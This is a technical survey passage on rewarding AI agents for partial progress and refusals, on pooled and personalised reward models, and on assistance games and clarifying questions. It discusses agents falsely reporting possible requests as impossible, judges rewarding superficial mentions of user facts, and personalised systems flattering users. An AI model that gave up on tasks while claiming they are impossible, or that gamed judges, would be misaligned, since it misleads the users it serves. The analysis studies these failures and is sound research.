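A reward for progress gives the agent credit for whatever part of a task it can do. Sometimes that suits the user. In one of vivo AI Lab's examples, a user asks the agent to compare the price of headphones in two shops and order the cheaper pair, but the phone has no payment method set up. The comparison is useful by itself. The developers keep such a run as training data by cutting off the failed part and rewriting the request to ask only for the comparison. But if a user asks for a return trip and the agent books the outward flight before finding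 that there is no flight back, the formula would still reward the agent for half the progress, even though the user may be worse off than before.

The formula can reward a refusal properly if the judge treats telling the user that the request is impossible as the only necessary sub-goal. An agent that refuses immediately then earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one that first spends nine steps trying earns 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. This requires the judge to correctly identify the request as impossible. It would also need to allow for some checking, because an agent often can't tell whether an app supports something until it has looked.

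If nobody knows in advance whether a request is possible, the reward has to balance two errors: attempting an impossible request and reporting a possible one as impossible. Let f be the probability that the request is possible and s the agent's chance of success if it is. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, 0 for a failed attempt, 0.5 for a correct report of impossibility and −0.5 for a false one. The expected reward is fs for attempting and 0.5(1 − f) − 0.5f = 0.5 − f for reporting. With s = 0.8, reporting is better when f is below about 0.28. If a correct report earned 0, the agent would never gain by making one. If a false report earned 0 instead of −0.5, the agent would give up on any request with f below about 0.38.

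Detecting false reports is the difficult part. A reward for giving up whenever every attempt fails has the same weakness as BET's, because it also rewards abandoning requests that are merely hard for the current model. That may be acceptable for a user who only wants to save time, but the agent would mislead the user if it said the task couldn't be done.

Benchmark designers can avoid this uncertainty by writing requests that they know to be impossible. MobileGUI-VBench, which vivo AI Lab built from 150 requests on 40 apps, includes some that an app doesn't support, some beyond the agent's abilities and some that defy common sense. The agent succeeds on these by refusing or asking for clarification. In close to 40 per cent of the requests, it should consult the user. It fails if it makes a payment without consulting them, even if it does everything else correctly. An earlier version of the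 benchmark had no requests that the agent should refuse, so a model that never refused could score well on it.

The table compares success on this benchmark with success on AndroidWorld, a public benchmark of phone tasks.

| | AndroidWorld | MobileGUI-VBench |
|---|---|---|
| BlueLM-GUI | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.3 | 64.2 |
| PhoneBuddy | 83.2 | 39.0 |
| Seed2.1-Pro | 72.4 | 82.3 |

The first three models are almost equally good at ordinary phone tasks but differ by up to 48 points on a benchmark that also tests refusing and consulting. Seed2.1-Pro, a model from ByteDance, shows the opposite pattern. A model can evidently be good at carrying out instructions without being good at judging when not to carry them out.

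The comparison doesn't isolate impossible requests, because the benchmark reports one success rate for all tasks and also contains more tasks in which one step depends on the result of another. Its designers chose the request types partly from their own models' failures and trained BlueLM-GUI in the behaviour the benchmark tests, which gives that model an advantage. They trained it to ask when an instruction is ambiguous and to hand over control before a payment or deletion, so refusing is only one of the ways it can stop.

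## Reward models that take the user as an input

An instruction usually leaves out much of what its author wants, such as how long the answer should be. Language model developers fill these gaps with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Most reward models receive only the request and the response, so they give a response the same score no matter who asked.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

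The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = logistic(r(a) − r(b)),

where r is the reward. A gap of 0 between the two rewards means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73 per cent choose a, and a gap of 3 means that 95 per cent do. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If there are only two responses and a share p of the choices favour a, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

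Suppose 51 of 100 users strongly prefer a short answer and always choose it, while the other 49 always choose a long one. The pooled reward gap is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. The gap would be the same if all 100 users were almost indifferent and each picked the short answer 51 per cent of the time. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from the choices without knowing who made each one. Either answer would suit the indifferent users, but giving everyone the same answer would disappoint about half of the divided population.

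A policy that maximises the pooled reward gives everyone the short answer. Under GRPO's normalisation, a reward gap of 0.04 can count as much as a gap of 4. But if another term in the reward favours the long answer by 0.05, it outweighs the net preference of all 100 users.

Pooling also loses information about how much the choice matters to each user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about it lowers utility by 1 for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 20 for the rest. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include the information if it must treat all users the same. But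 four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the pooled reward gap is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

### Pooling as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses, a pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another response. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It covers every kind of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model.

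As an example, suppose 51 users rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but the pooled reward ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of Borda voting. It may not be a failure here, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 49 users. The influence of C is harder to defend, because removing C from the comparisons would put A ahead of B without changing any user's opinion of A or B.

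Users can also gain by lying. If the 51 users who like A best pretend to like B least, the averages become 51 per cent for A, 50 for C and 49 for B, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who supply comparisons therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The analogy with voting has limits. Elections have a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, citing Dai and Fleisig, notes that a language model can produce a vast range of related responses, and that the model changes as developers collect data. The responses people compare can therefore shift during training, and the Borda ranking can shift with them.

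As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model estimate a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. Responses that people disagree about get a wide range, and a cautious system can avoid those whose reward might be low. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this caution greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method can detect that people disagree, but it can't identify which response a particular user wants.

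### Ways to put the user into the reward

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) describes two common ways to personalize a reward model. One gives a shared model some information about the user, such as a written description, a few earlier choices, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the user). The model then needs no extra training for a new user, but the reward can only be as good as that information. The other gives each user their own parameters, in a separate model or in a small add-on to a shared one. This can capture finer differences between users but tends to overfit, because one person rarely supplies more than a few choices.

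Many recent methods combine a few features shared by all users with a short list of weights for each user. The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + …,

where x is the request, y is the response, the φs are the shared features and the ws are the user's weights. Suppose the features are brevity and technical depth. A short answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for depth, and a long answer scores 0.1 and 0.8.

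| | Weights | Short answer | Long answer | Chance of choosing short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 1 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 86% |
| Ben | 1, 4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 17% |
| Average of their weights | 2, 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 52% |

The average user looks indifferent again, but the system now needs only two numbers to represent Ana or Ben. Suppose a new user starts with the average weights and chooses the short answer, which has 0.8 more brevity and 0.6 less depth. A training step of size 1 multiplies these differences by the prediction error, 1 − 0.525, and adds the results to the weights, which become 2.38 for brevity and 2.215 for depth. The predicted chance that this user chooses the short answer rises from 52 to 64 per cent. The system can't tell from one choice whether the user likes brevity or dislikes depth, so the step changes both weights.

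The starting point matters when a user has made only a few choices, and the average weights may not be the best place to start. In Meta Reward Modeling, Cai and colleagues train the starting point itself:

1. Start from the shared weights and adjust them in a few steps to fit some of one user's choices.
2. Test the adjusted weights on that user's other choices.
3. Change the starting weights and the shared features so that the adjusted weights would have done better in step 2.

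The method gives extra influence to users whose choices are still hard to predict in step 2, so that training doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes. But some users may be hard to predict because they choose carelessly, and their extra influence would add noise. Cai and colleagues report that the method consistently beats earlier ones when users have given little feedback.

The permitted range of weights also matters. Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe), a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With a single feature, every user's weight is 1, so all users must rank responses in the same order. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRe with a method that allows negative weights, using simulated users who often had opposite tastes. With one feature, LoRe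 predicted 51 per cent of new choices correctly and the other method predicted 89 per cent. LoRe also reached 89 per cent with two features, because it can learn a feature and its opposite.

Training does not guarantee that a learned feature corresponds to a recognisable quality such as brevity. If the model instead learned "brevity plus depth" and "brevity minus depth", Ana's weights would be 2 and 1, and her reward for every response would stay the same. Eldagla and colleagues show that the same holds for any reversible recombination of the features when weights can be negative. If a developer labels one feature "brevity" and gives users a slider for it, the slider may therefore control something else.

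### Keeping track of uncertainty about the user

The methods above give each user one set of weights, whether the user has made three choices or three hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent the user as a normal distribution over positions in a space of preferences. An encoder turns each of the user's choices into a distribution with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the method multiplies these distributions together. In one dimension this gives

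mean = Σ(mᵢ/vᵢ) / Σ(1/vᵢ) and variance = 1 / Σ(1/vᵢ).

Suppose a clear choice suggests position 1 with variance 1, and a vague one suggests position 4 with variance 4. The combined mean is 1.6, which is closer to 1 than the plain average of 2.5 is, and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either original variance.

Each shared feature also has a distribution in this space, and a user gets a higher weight on features whose distributions are similar to their own. When the weights are spread over features that disagree, the method makes a less confident prediction. Let m be the weighted average of the reward gaps that the features assign to a pair of responses, and let v be their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

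logistic(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

If one feature gives a gap of 4, another gives −2 and the user weights the two equally, then m = 1 and v = 9. The prediction is 62 per cent instead of the 73 per cent that a gap of 1 would normally produce. In training, such uncertain comparisons have less influence on the reward model.

The variance formula doesn't account for disagreement between choices. Two choices that suggest positions −3 and 3, each with variance 1, give a combined variance of 0.5, just as they would if they had agreed. The conflict can still show up later in the weights, because a user at position 0 is equally far from features at −3 and 3 and gets equal weights on them. But if there is a feature at 0, the method confidently assigns the user to it, although neither choice supported that position.

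For a new user, the encoder produces the weights in one pass with no further training. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks, for both familiar and new users. But the final reward is still a single weighted sum, so a policy trained on it gets no information about how uncertain the estimate is. An agent with this information could use it to decide whether to ask the user a question.

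### Changing the comparison group in training

Even a good user-conditioned reward can lose its differences during training, since GRPO can erase the distinction between a strict user's penalty for wrong answers and a lenient user's. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the group's mean and standard deviation with running figures for users who have similar preferences:

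advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p,

where R is the reward for the response, and μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for preference group p. The developers need to know which group each user belongs to, either from user profiles or by clustering users.

Suppose one preference group's rewards have averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Eight responses to a new prompt average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO gives a response with a reward of 0.45 an advantage of −0.5 because the reward is below the average for that prompt. Personalized GRPO gives the same response +0.75 because it compares the reward with the preference group's past average instead.

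Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO favours the majority because it treats rewards from different kinds of user as interchangeable. But in their definition of GRPO, all responses in a group answer one prompt for one user, so the group's mean doesn't mix users. The benefit probably comes from using the same scale for every prompt. For the strict user, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −4. If μ_p = −1 and σ_p = 2, the advantages are 1, 0.5 and −1.5. A wrong answer is then 2 below declining and a right one is 0.5 above it, so the penalty keeps its fourfold weight whatever mixture of responses a group contains. However, the advantages are noisier, because the calculation no longer corrects for how easy each prompt is.

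Personalized GRPO did modestly better than GRPO when Qwen3-8B had to pick which of four films a user watched next, with an accuracy of 65.8 per cent compared with 63.8 per cent. In training, ten preference groups also worked better than one. The main reward was for picking the right film, so the test doesn't cover users who would judge the same response differently.

### Whether the users are diverse enough

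Shared features are useful only if the choices of the users in the training data reveal them. Suppose all of those users care three times as much about brevity as about depth, with weights such as (3, 1), (6, 2) and (1.5, 0.5). Their choices then depend only on 3 × brevity + depth. The short answer and another answer with a brevity of 0.7 and a depth of 0.8 both score 2.9. No amount of data from these users can separate the two answers, but Ben would value them at 1.7 and 3.9. If Ben arrives after training, no choice of weights on the learned combination will give him the right reward.

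In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) turns this idea into a general condition. With J shared features, it is enough that the users' weights point in J independent directions, meaning that the average of the matrix w_u w_uᵀ over users has full rank. A weaker condition, which Kang calls necessary and sufficient, requires diversity only where an error in the features could change some user's best response. This condition concerns finding the best responses because the features themselves can't be recovered uniquely.

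If the condition holds, a simple learner that always relies on its best current estimate has a bounded total regret, however long it runs. If it fails, every learner in a broad class has a total regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The theorem assumes:

- a fixed, finite set of users who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two responses
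- true rewards that have the shared-feature form and belong to a suitably bounded family of candidates
- a best response for each user and request that beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin.

The last assumption seems to make the diversity condition redundant. Suppose a learner has nearly correct weights, and its errors in the features hardly affect the rewards of any existing user. Its estimated rewards are then nearly correct for all of these users, and because each best response leads by a fixed margin, the learner still picks the right one. Errors that hardly affect existing users' rewards therefore can't harm those users, so under these assumptions the condition always holds and the claimed lower bound never applies. Kang's result for learning from a fixed dataset also suggests that the condition is redundant, because its formal statement includes the other assumptions but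 not diversity.

Diversity still matters in the cases the assumptions exclude, such as newcomers like Ben and users with near ties between responses. Kang's simulations all use diverse users, so they don't test what happens without diversity. In the main simulation, with ten users and ten features, almost all the regret came in the first 200,000 of 400,000 rounds.

### What happens with real users

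So far, there is little evidence from real data to support these methods. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part, and fitted them to PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who made each choice. On Community Alignment, the common part raised accuracy to 67 per cent, from 64 per cent for an existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users, personal weights learned from 5 to 50 choices never beat the common part alone, and with five choices they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The personal part did not reliably improve accuracy on PRISM either.

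The method can find strong personal preferences. On simulated users with planted preferences, rewards fitted to each user were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a single shared reward. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. But Eldagla and colleagues took their features from the frozen internal representations of one ordinary reward model, which may have discarded the details that distinguish real users. Lee and colleagues retrained the underlying model and reported gains on PRISM, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Some earlier evidence for personal rewards is also in doubt because, according to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers told them privately that a preprocessing bug had affected its published accuracies.

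*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes and the second about 1.5. They also rated the second kind 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, so a reward model can sometimes pick the right response without knowing anything about the user. The table shows how often five of the reward models did.

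| | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry, trained for the test | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL, personalised | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL, personalised | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that even the best reward models do poorly at personalisation, but by default they left the user's profile out of the input because ordinary reward models do worse with the raw profile included. The scores for Gemini and Skywork therefore measure how well general quality predicts a user's wishes, not how well these models use information about the user. The test also disadvantages the personalised methods because it has only one question per user, so methods that learn from several choices by the same person had to be adapted. Even so, VPL beat the pooled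 model by about 10 points on lifestyle questions and 6 on society questions.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied the whole process using 550 real conversations from 50 users. Language models extracted facts about each user, selected the relevant ones and wrote a personalised response. The models made errors at every stage. For example, a model might conclude from a single translation request that the user was learning French. Human annotators considered about 20 per cent of the extracted facts relevant to a new prompt, while the models considered 40 to 60 per cent relevant.

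In the last stage, the models received only the facts that most annotators thought relevant. The annotators still judged 54.6 per cent of the personalised responses to be no better than a generic response. Some language model judges gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning. The annotators hardly cared about these mentions, so training on those judges' scores could teach a model to mention such facts without improving its answers.

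Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. Much of the difficulty may come from disagreement among the annotators, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.325 with one another. The annotators were also judging responses written for other people, who might have rated the responses differently. These reward models predicted a general judgement, so they could not have captured such differences.

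### Personal preferences and shared standards

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on length, formality and tone gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three respects. Gârbacea invokes Arrow's theorem, under which no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but takes from it the broader point that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement.

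Critics of personalisation reply that shared standards let people know what to expect from a system and let regulators hold its developers to account. If every user gets a different model, an auditor who has tested one version knows little about the others. Gârbacea answers with "bounded personalisation", in which style, length, format and technical level can vary freely because they mainly affect the user. Personalisation on value-laden topics or for vulnerable users needs safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must be the same for everyone.

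Whether a developer can enforce such limits depends partly on the form of the reward. If each user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe, the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted average of their differences on the shared features. If a dangerous response scores lower than a safe one on every feature, it also gets a lower reward for every possible user, so an auditor needs to check only the features. Negative weights make it easier to represent opposite tastes, but they remove this guarantee. A developer who wants them could add a separate safety term that no user can change. For example, if two responses differ by at most 1 on each style feature and the absolute values of a user's weights add up to at most 4, style cannot outweigh a safety penalty of 5.

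Such a safety term still needs a shared definition of what is dangerous, so bounded personalisation reduces the need to combine people's preferences but does not remove it. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree.

Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps users with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true only if the system estimates each user's preferences well. The accuracy lost after five choices in Eldagla and colleagues' experiment suggests that a poor estimate can serve a user worse than the pooled reward. Better estimates require more personal information, which can be sensitive. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would need to know or infer a student's family income. Personalised systems may also flatter users or change what they want.

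The decision whether to answer or decline doesn't fully fit these categories, because users differ in how much risk they tolerate, while the standard for factual accuracy is supposed to be the same for everyone. A system that reports its confidence accurately can keep that standard and still let each user choose how confident it must be before it answers, provided that a wrong answer would harm nobody else.

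## Acting while the user's preferences are uncertain

An agent often has to act before it has seen enough of a user's choices to estimate what that user wants. It can choose a policy that no plausible user would find very bad, learn about the user while they work together, or ask. A user who knows the right trade-off can also state it as a set of weights.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret

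Suppose an agent has three policies that score differently on speed and care. The user wants only one of these qualities, and the agent doesn't know which.

| | Speed | Care | Regret if the user wants speed | Regret if the user wants care | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Careful policy | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Balanced policy | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

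The balanced policy is the safe choice because it is never more than 3 points worse than the best policy for the user. This follows the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, or regret. If the agent can ask "speed or care?", it needs only one answer to choose the best policy and avoid any shortfall.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to agents that act over many steps. As in the linear programs for expectation alignment, a list f gives the policy's discounted frequency for each action in each state. With a matching list r of rewards, the policy's value is r·f. The agent then looks for the policy that achieves

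min over f of max over r and g of (r·g − r·f),

where r can be any reward function the user might have and g can be any rival policy.

Unlike maximin, the worst-case rule in inverse reward design, minimax regret needs no reference point, because each regret compares policies under a single reward. Maximin also selects the balanced policy here, but it would select the careful one if every care score were 10 points lower, while the regrets would stay the same. However, minimax regret does not account for how likely each kind of user is. If nine in ten users want speed, the fast policy scores 9.2 on average and the balanced one 6.9, but minimax regret still selects the balanced one.

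### Asking only about the rewards that matter

Most users want some mixture of speed and care. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on care. The balanced policy is best when w is between 3/7 and 4/7, and its largest regret over all values of w is still 3. The agent can ask whether w is at least 0.5. It should choose the fast policy if the answer is yes and the careful policy if the answer is no. Either answer reduces the largest regret to 0.5, although the agent still knows w only roughly.

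Regan and Boutilier's procedure works the same way with many unknown rewards:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state.
2. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, along with the reward function and rival policy that cause that regret.
3. For each action in each state, multiply the gap between the bounds by how often the chosen policy or its rival takes that action, whichever is higher. Select the action with the highest result.
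4. Ask the user whether its reward is at least the midpoint between the bounds. Either answer halves the gap.
5. Repeat until the worst-case regret is low enough.

In 20 randomly generated tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, the procedure found a policy with zero worst-case regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions mainly proved this. At that point the gaps between the bounds still added up to 68 per cent of their original total. Always asking about the largest gap instead cut that total to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly, because many questions were about actions that no good policy would take.

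A larger test, with 900 combinations of state and action, involved allocating computing resources to two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the combinations.

Simulated users answered all these questions correctly. A real person might not tolerate 100 questions, and might also misunderstand them, because the procedure needs the immediate reward for an action, while people tend to judge how good a situation is overall, as most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study did. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this confusion but don't resolve it.

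### Games in which only the human knows the reward

In Regan and Boutilier's procedure, the user only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second player. In its game, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

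Because the robot's score is the human's reward, the robot benefits from learning about θ and the human benefits from teaching the robot, without separate rewards for learning or teaching. The robot also serves the human's desires without adopting them. If it learns that the human wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for the human, not for itself.

Learning a reward first and acting on it later is a special case, in which the human demonstrates and the robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

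Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's production. In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

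The best demonstration can therefore differ from what an expert would do alone, and a robot that assumes they are the same will misread people who are trying to teach. In this example, the gain from teaching is small. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total reward from 69 to about 69.3, because it helps only people who are nearly indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clear advantage for teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited several good spots and so taught the robot more about the map.

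In the full game, the robot can also act, ask and learn at the same time, which makes each of the human's actions harder to interpret. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the right conclusion to draw from an action depends on the human's entire policy. If the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot should conclude that they are exactly indifferent between the two if they are an expert ignoring the robot, but only roughly indifferent if they are teaching it.

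### People who are still learning what they like

Assistance games usually assume that people know their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In each round, a person requests one of several options, and the robot decides which option the person gets. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees.

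Providing whatever a person requests most often works if they know what they like and make only occasional mistakes, but it can fail permanently if they are still learning. For example, someone might get a bad portion of a usually good dish and request a different one next time. If the robot keeps ordering the second dish, the person never finds out that the first was better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by occasionally ordering each dish, less and less often over time, as long as the person most often requests the dish with the best average so far.

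They tested robots on simulated learners with four options, 50 rounds and a reward of 0 or 1 per round. The table shows how much the robot changed the learner's total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of the learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
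| Each option according to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options with uncertain rewards | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, a robot that ignored learning was worse than no robot. The second learner does poorly alone but benefits most from help, because each of its requests reveals whether its last reward was 1 or 0, which lets the robot do the learning itself. With the robot's help, it performed close to the level of the best unassisted learner.

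A person could go further and use requests purely as a code, asking for option 1 after any success and option 0 after any failure. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that such codes can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them differently, for example by taking each request literally. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the robot's model of how the person learns also mattered, and only a robot with the right model helped the first learner in the table. No people took part in these experiments, so it is unclear which of these learners, if any, resembles a real user.

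### A test with a vast number of goals

Few developers have used assistance games. Chan's later *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* attributes this to the difficulty of applying them to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, the usual method was to train a reward model on people's choices and then train the system to maximise the reward model's score, with no human acting alongside the system.

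The largest test so far appears to be *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 when either places or removes a block correctly, and −1 when either does so wrongly.

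An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions separately, and used those predictions to search for good actions. With a simulated person, this assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper reduced them only to 241.

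The simulated person had to behave realistically. Simulations that only maximised the reward finished over 95 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Simulations that only imitated people were too slow. The best approach combined imitation with planning, using data from just five people.

In a study with human participants, people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections, such as when it removed similar blocks after a person removed one or two wrong ones. However, every participant had an exact plan to follow, so the study did not test vague or changing preferences.

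Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues describe their algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* as the first provably efficient ones for learning in assistance games that the players repeat many times. They measure how far the players fall short of the best pair of policies they could have chosen in hindsight.

An assistant can also help without inferring the user's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to complete only highly predictable text, such as boilerplate code. The assistant leaves design decisions, where preferences differ, to the user.

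### One policy for many trade-offs

Some users can say what trade-off they want. A developer can then train one policy that takes the weights as an input, instead of a separate policy for each user. Training draws the weights at random and maximises the average of

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the policy's total scores on each quality. In the earlier example, such a policy would act like the fast policy when the weight on speed is above 4/7, like the careful one when it is below 3/7, and like the balanced one in between. Unlike the learned weights in personalised reward models, these weights come directly from the user, who can change them for each request.

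*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) applies this idea to ambiguous questions. The model can guess what the user meant, ask a clarifying question, or hedge by covering several meanings, and numerical coefficients determine which choice is best. For example, a guess might be right 60 per cent of the time, an answer after asking 95 per cent, and a hedged answer 90 per cent.

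| Cost of asking | Cost of hedging | Guess | Ask | Hedge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Hedge |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Guess |

The trained model reportedly responded to changes in the coefficients, and overall no alternative achieved higher accuracy at the same cost.

Weights can't express every preference, such as a minimum score for each quality. Suppose the balanced policy scored 6 for speed and 5 for care. At equal weights it would get 5.5, while the fast and careful policies would each get 6. At any other weights, at least one of those two would still beat it, so no weights would select it. But a user who needs at least 5 on both qualities would want the balanced policy, because the fast one scores 2 for care and the careful one scores 3 for speed. Alternating between the fast and careful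 policies would give a better average, but every run would fail to meet one of the user's minimums.

Weights also fail when the user wants something the scores don't measure. If the robot's scores cover only speed and care, no choice of weights will make it quiet.

### Whether a question is worth asking

Users who can't state their weights may still be able to answer a question. The value of a question is the expected score of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected score of the best action now. In the original speed-and-care example, suppose half of users want only speed and half want only care. Without asking, the agent does best with the balanced policy, which averages 6.5. After asking, it scores 10 or 9, for an average of 9.5. The question is worth 3 points, so the agent should ask when the burden on the user is less than that. If nine in ten users want only speed,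 the agent averages 9.2 without asking and 9.9 after asking, so the question is worth only 0.7.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model estimate this value. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
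2. It proposes several questions and simulates how the user would answer under each meaning.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates its scores, proposes an action and estimates how good that action would be.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. It asks the best question only if the result beats acting at once.

Many other methods ask whichever question most reduces uncertainty, but that question may have no value if every answer leads to the same action. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

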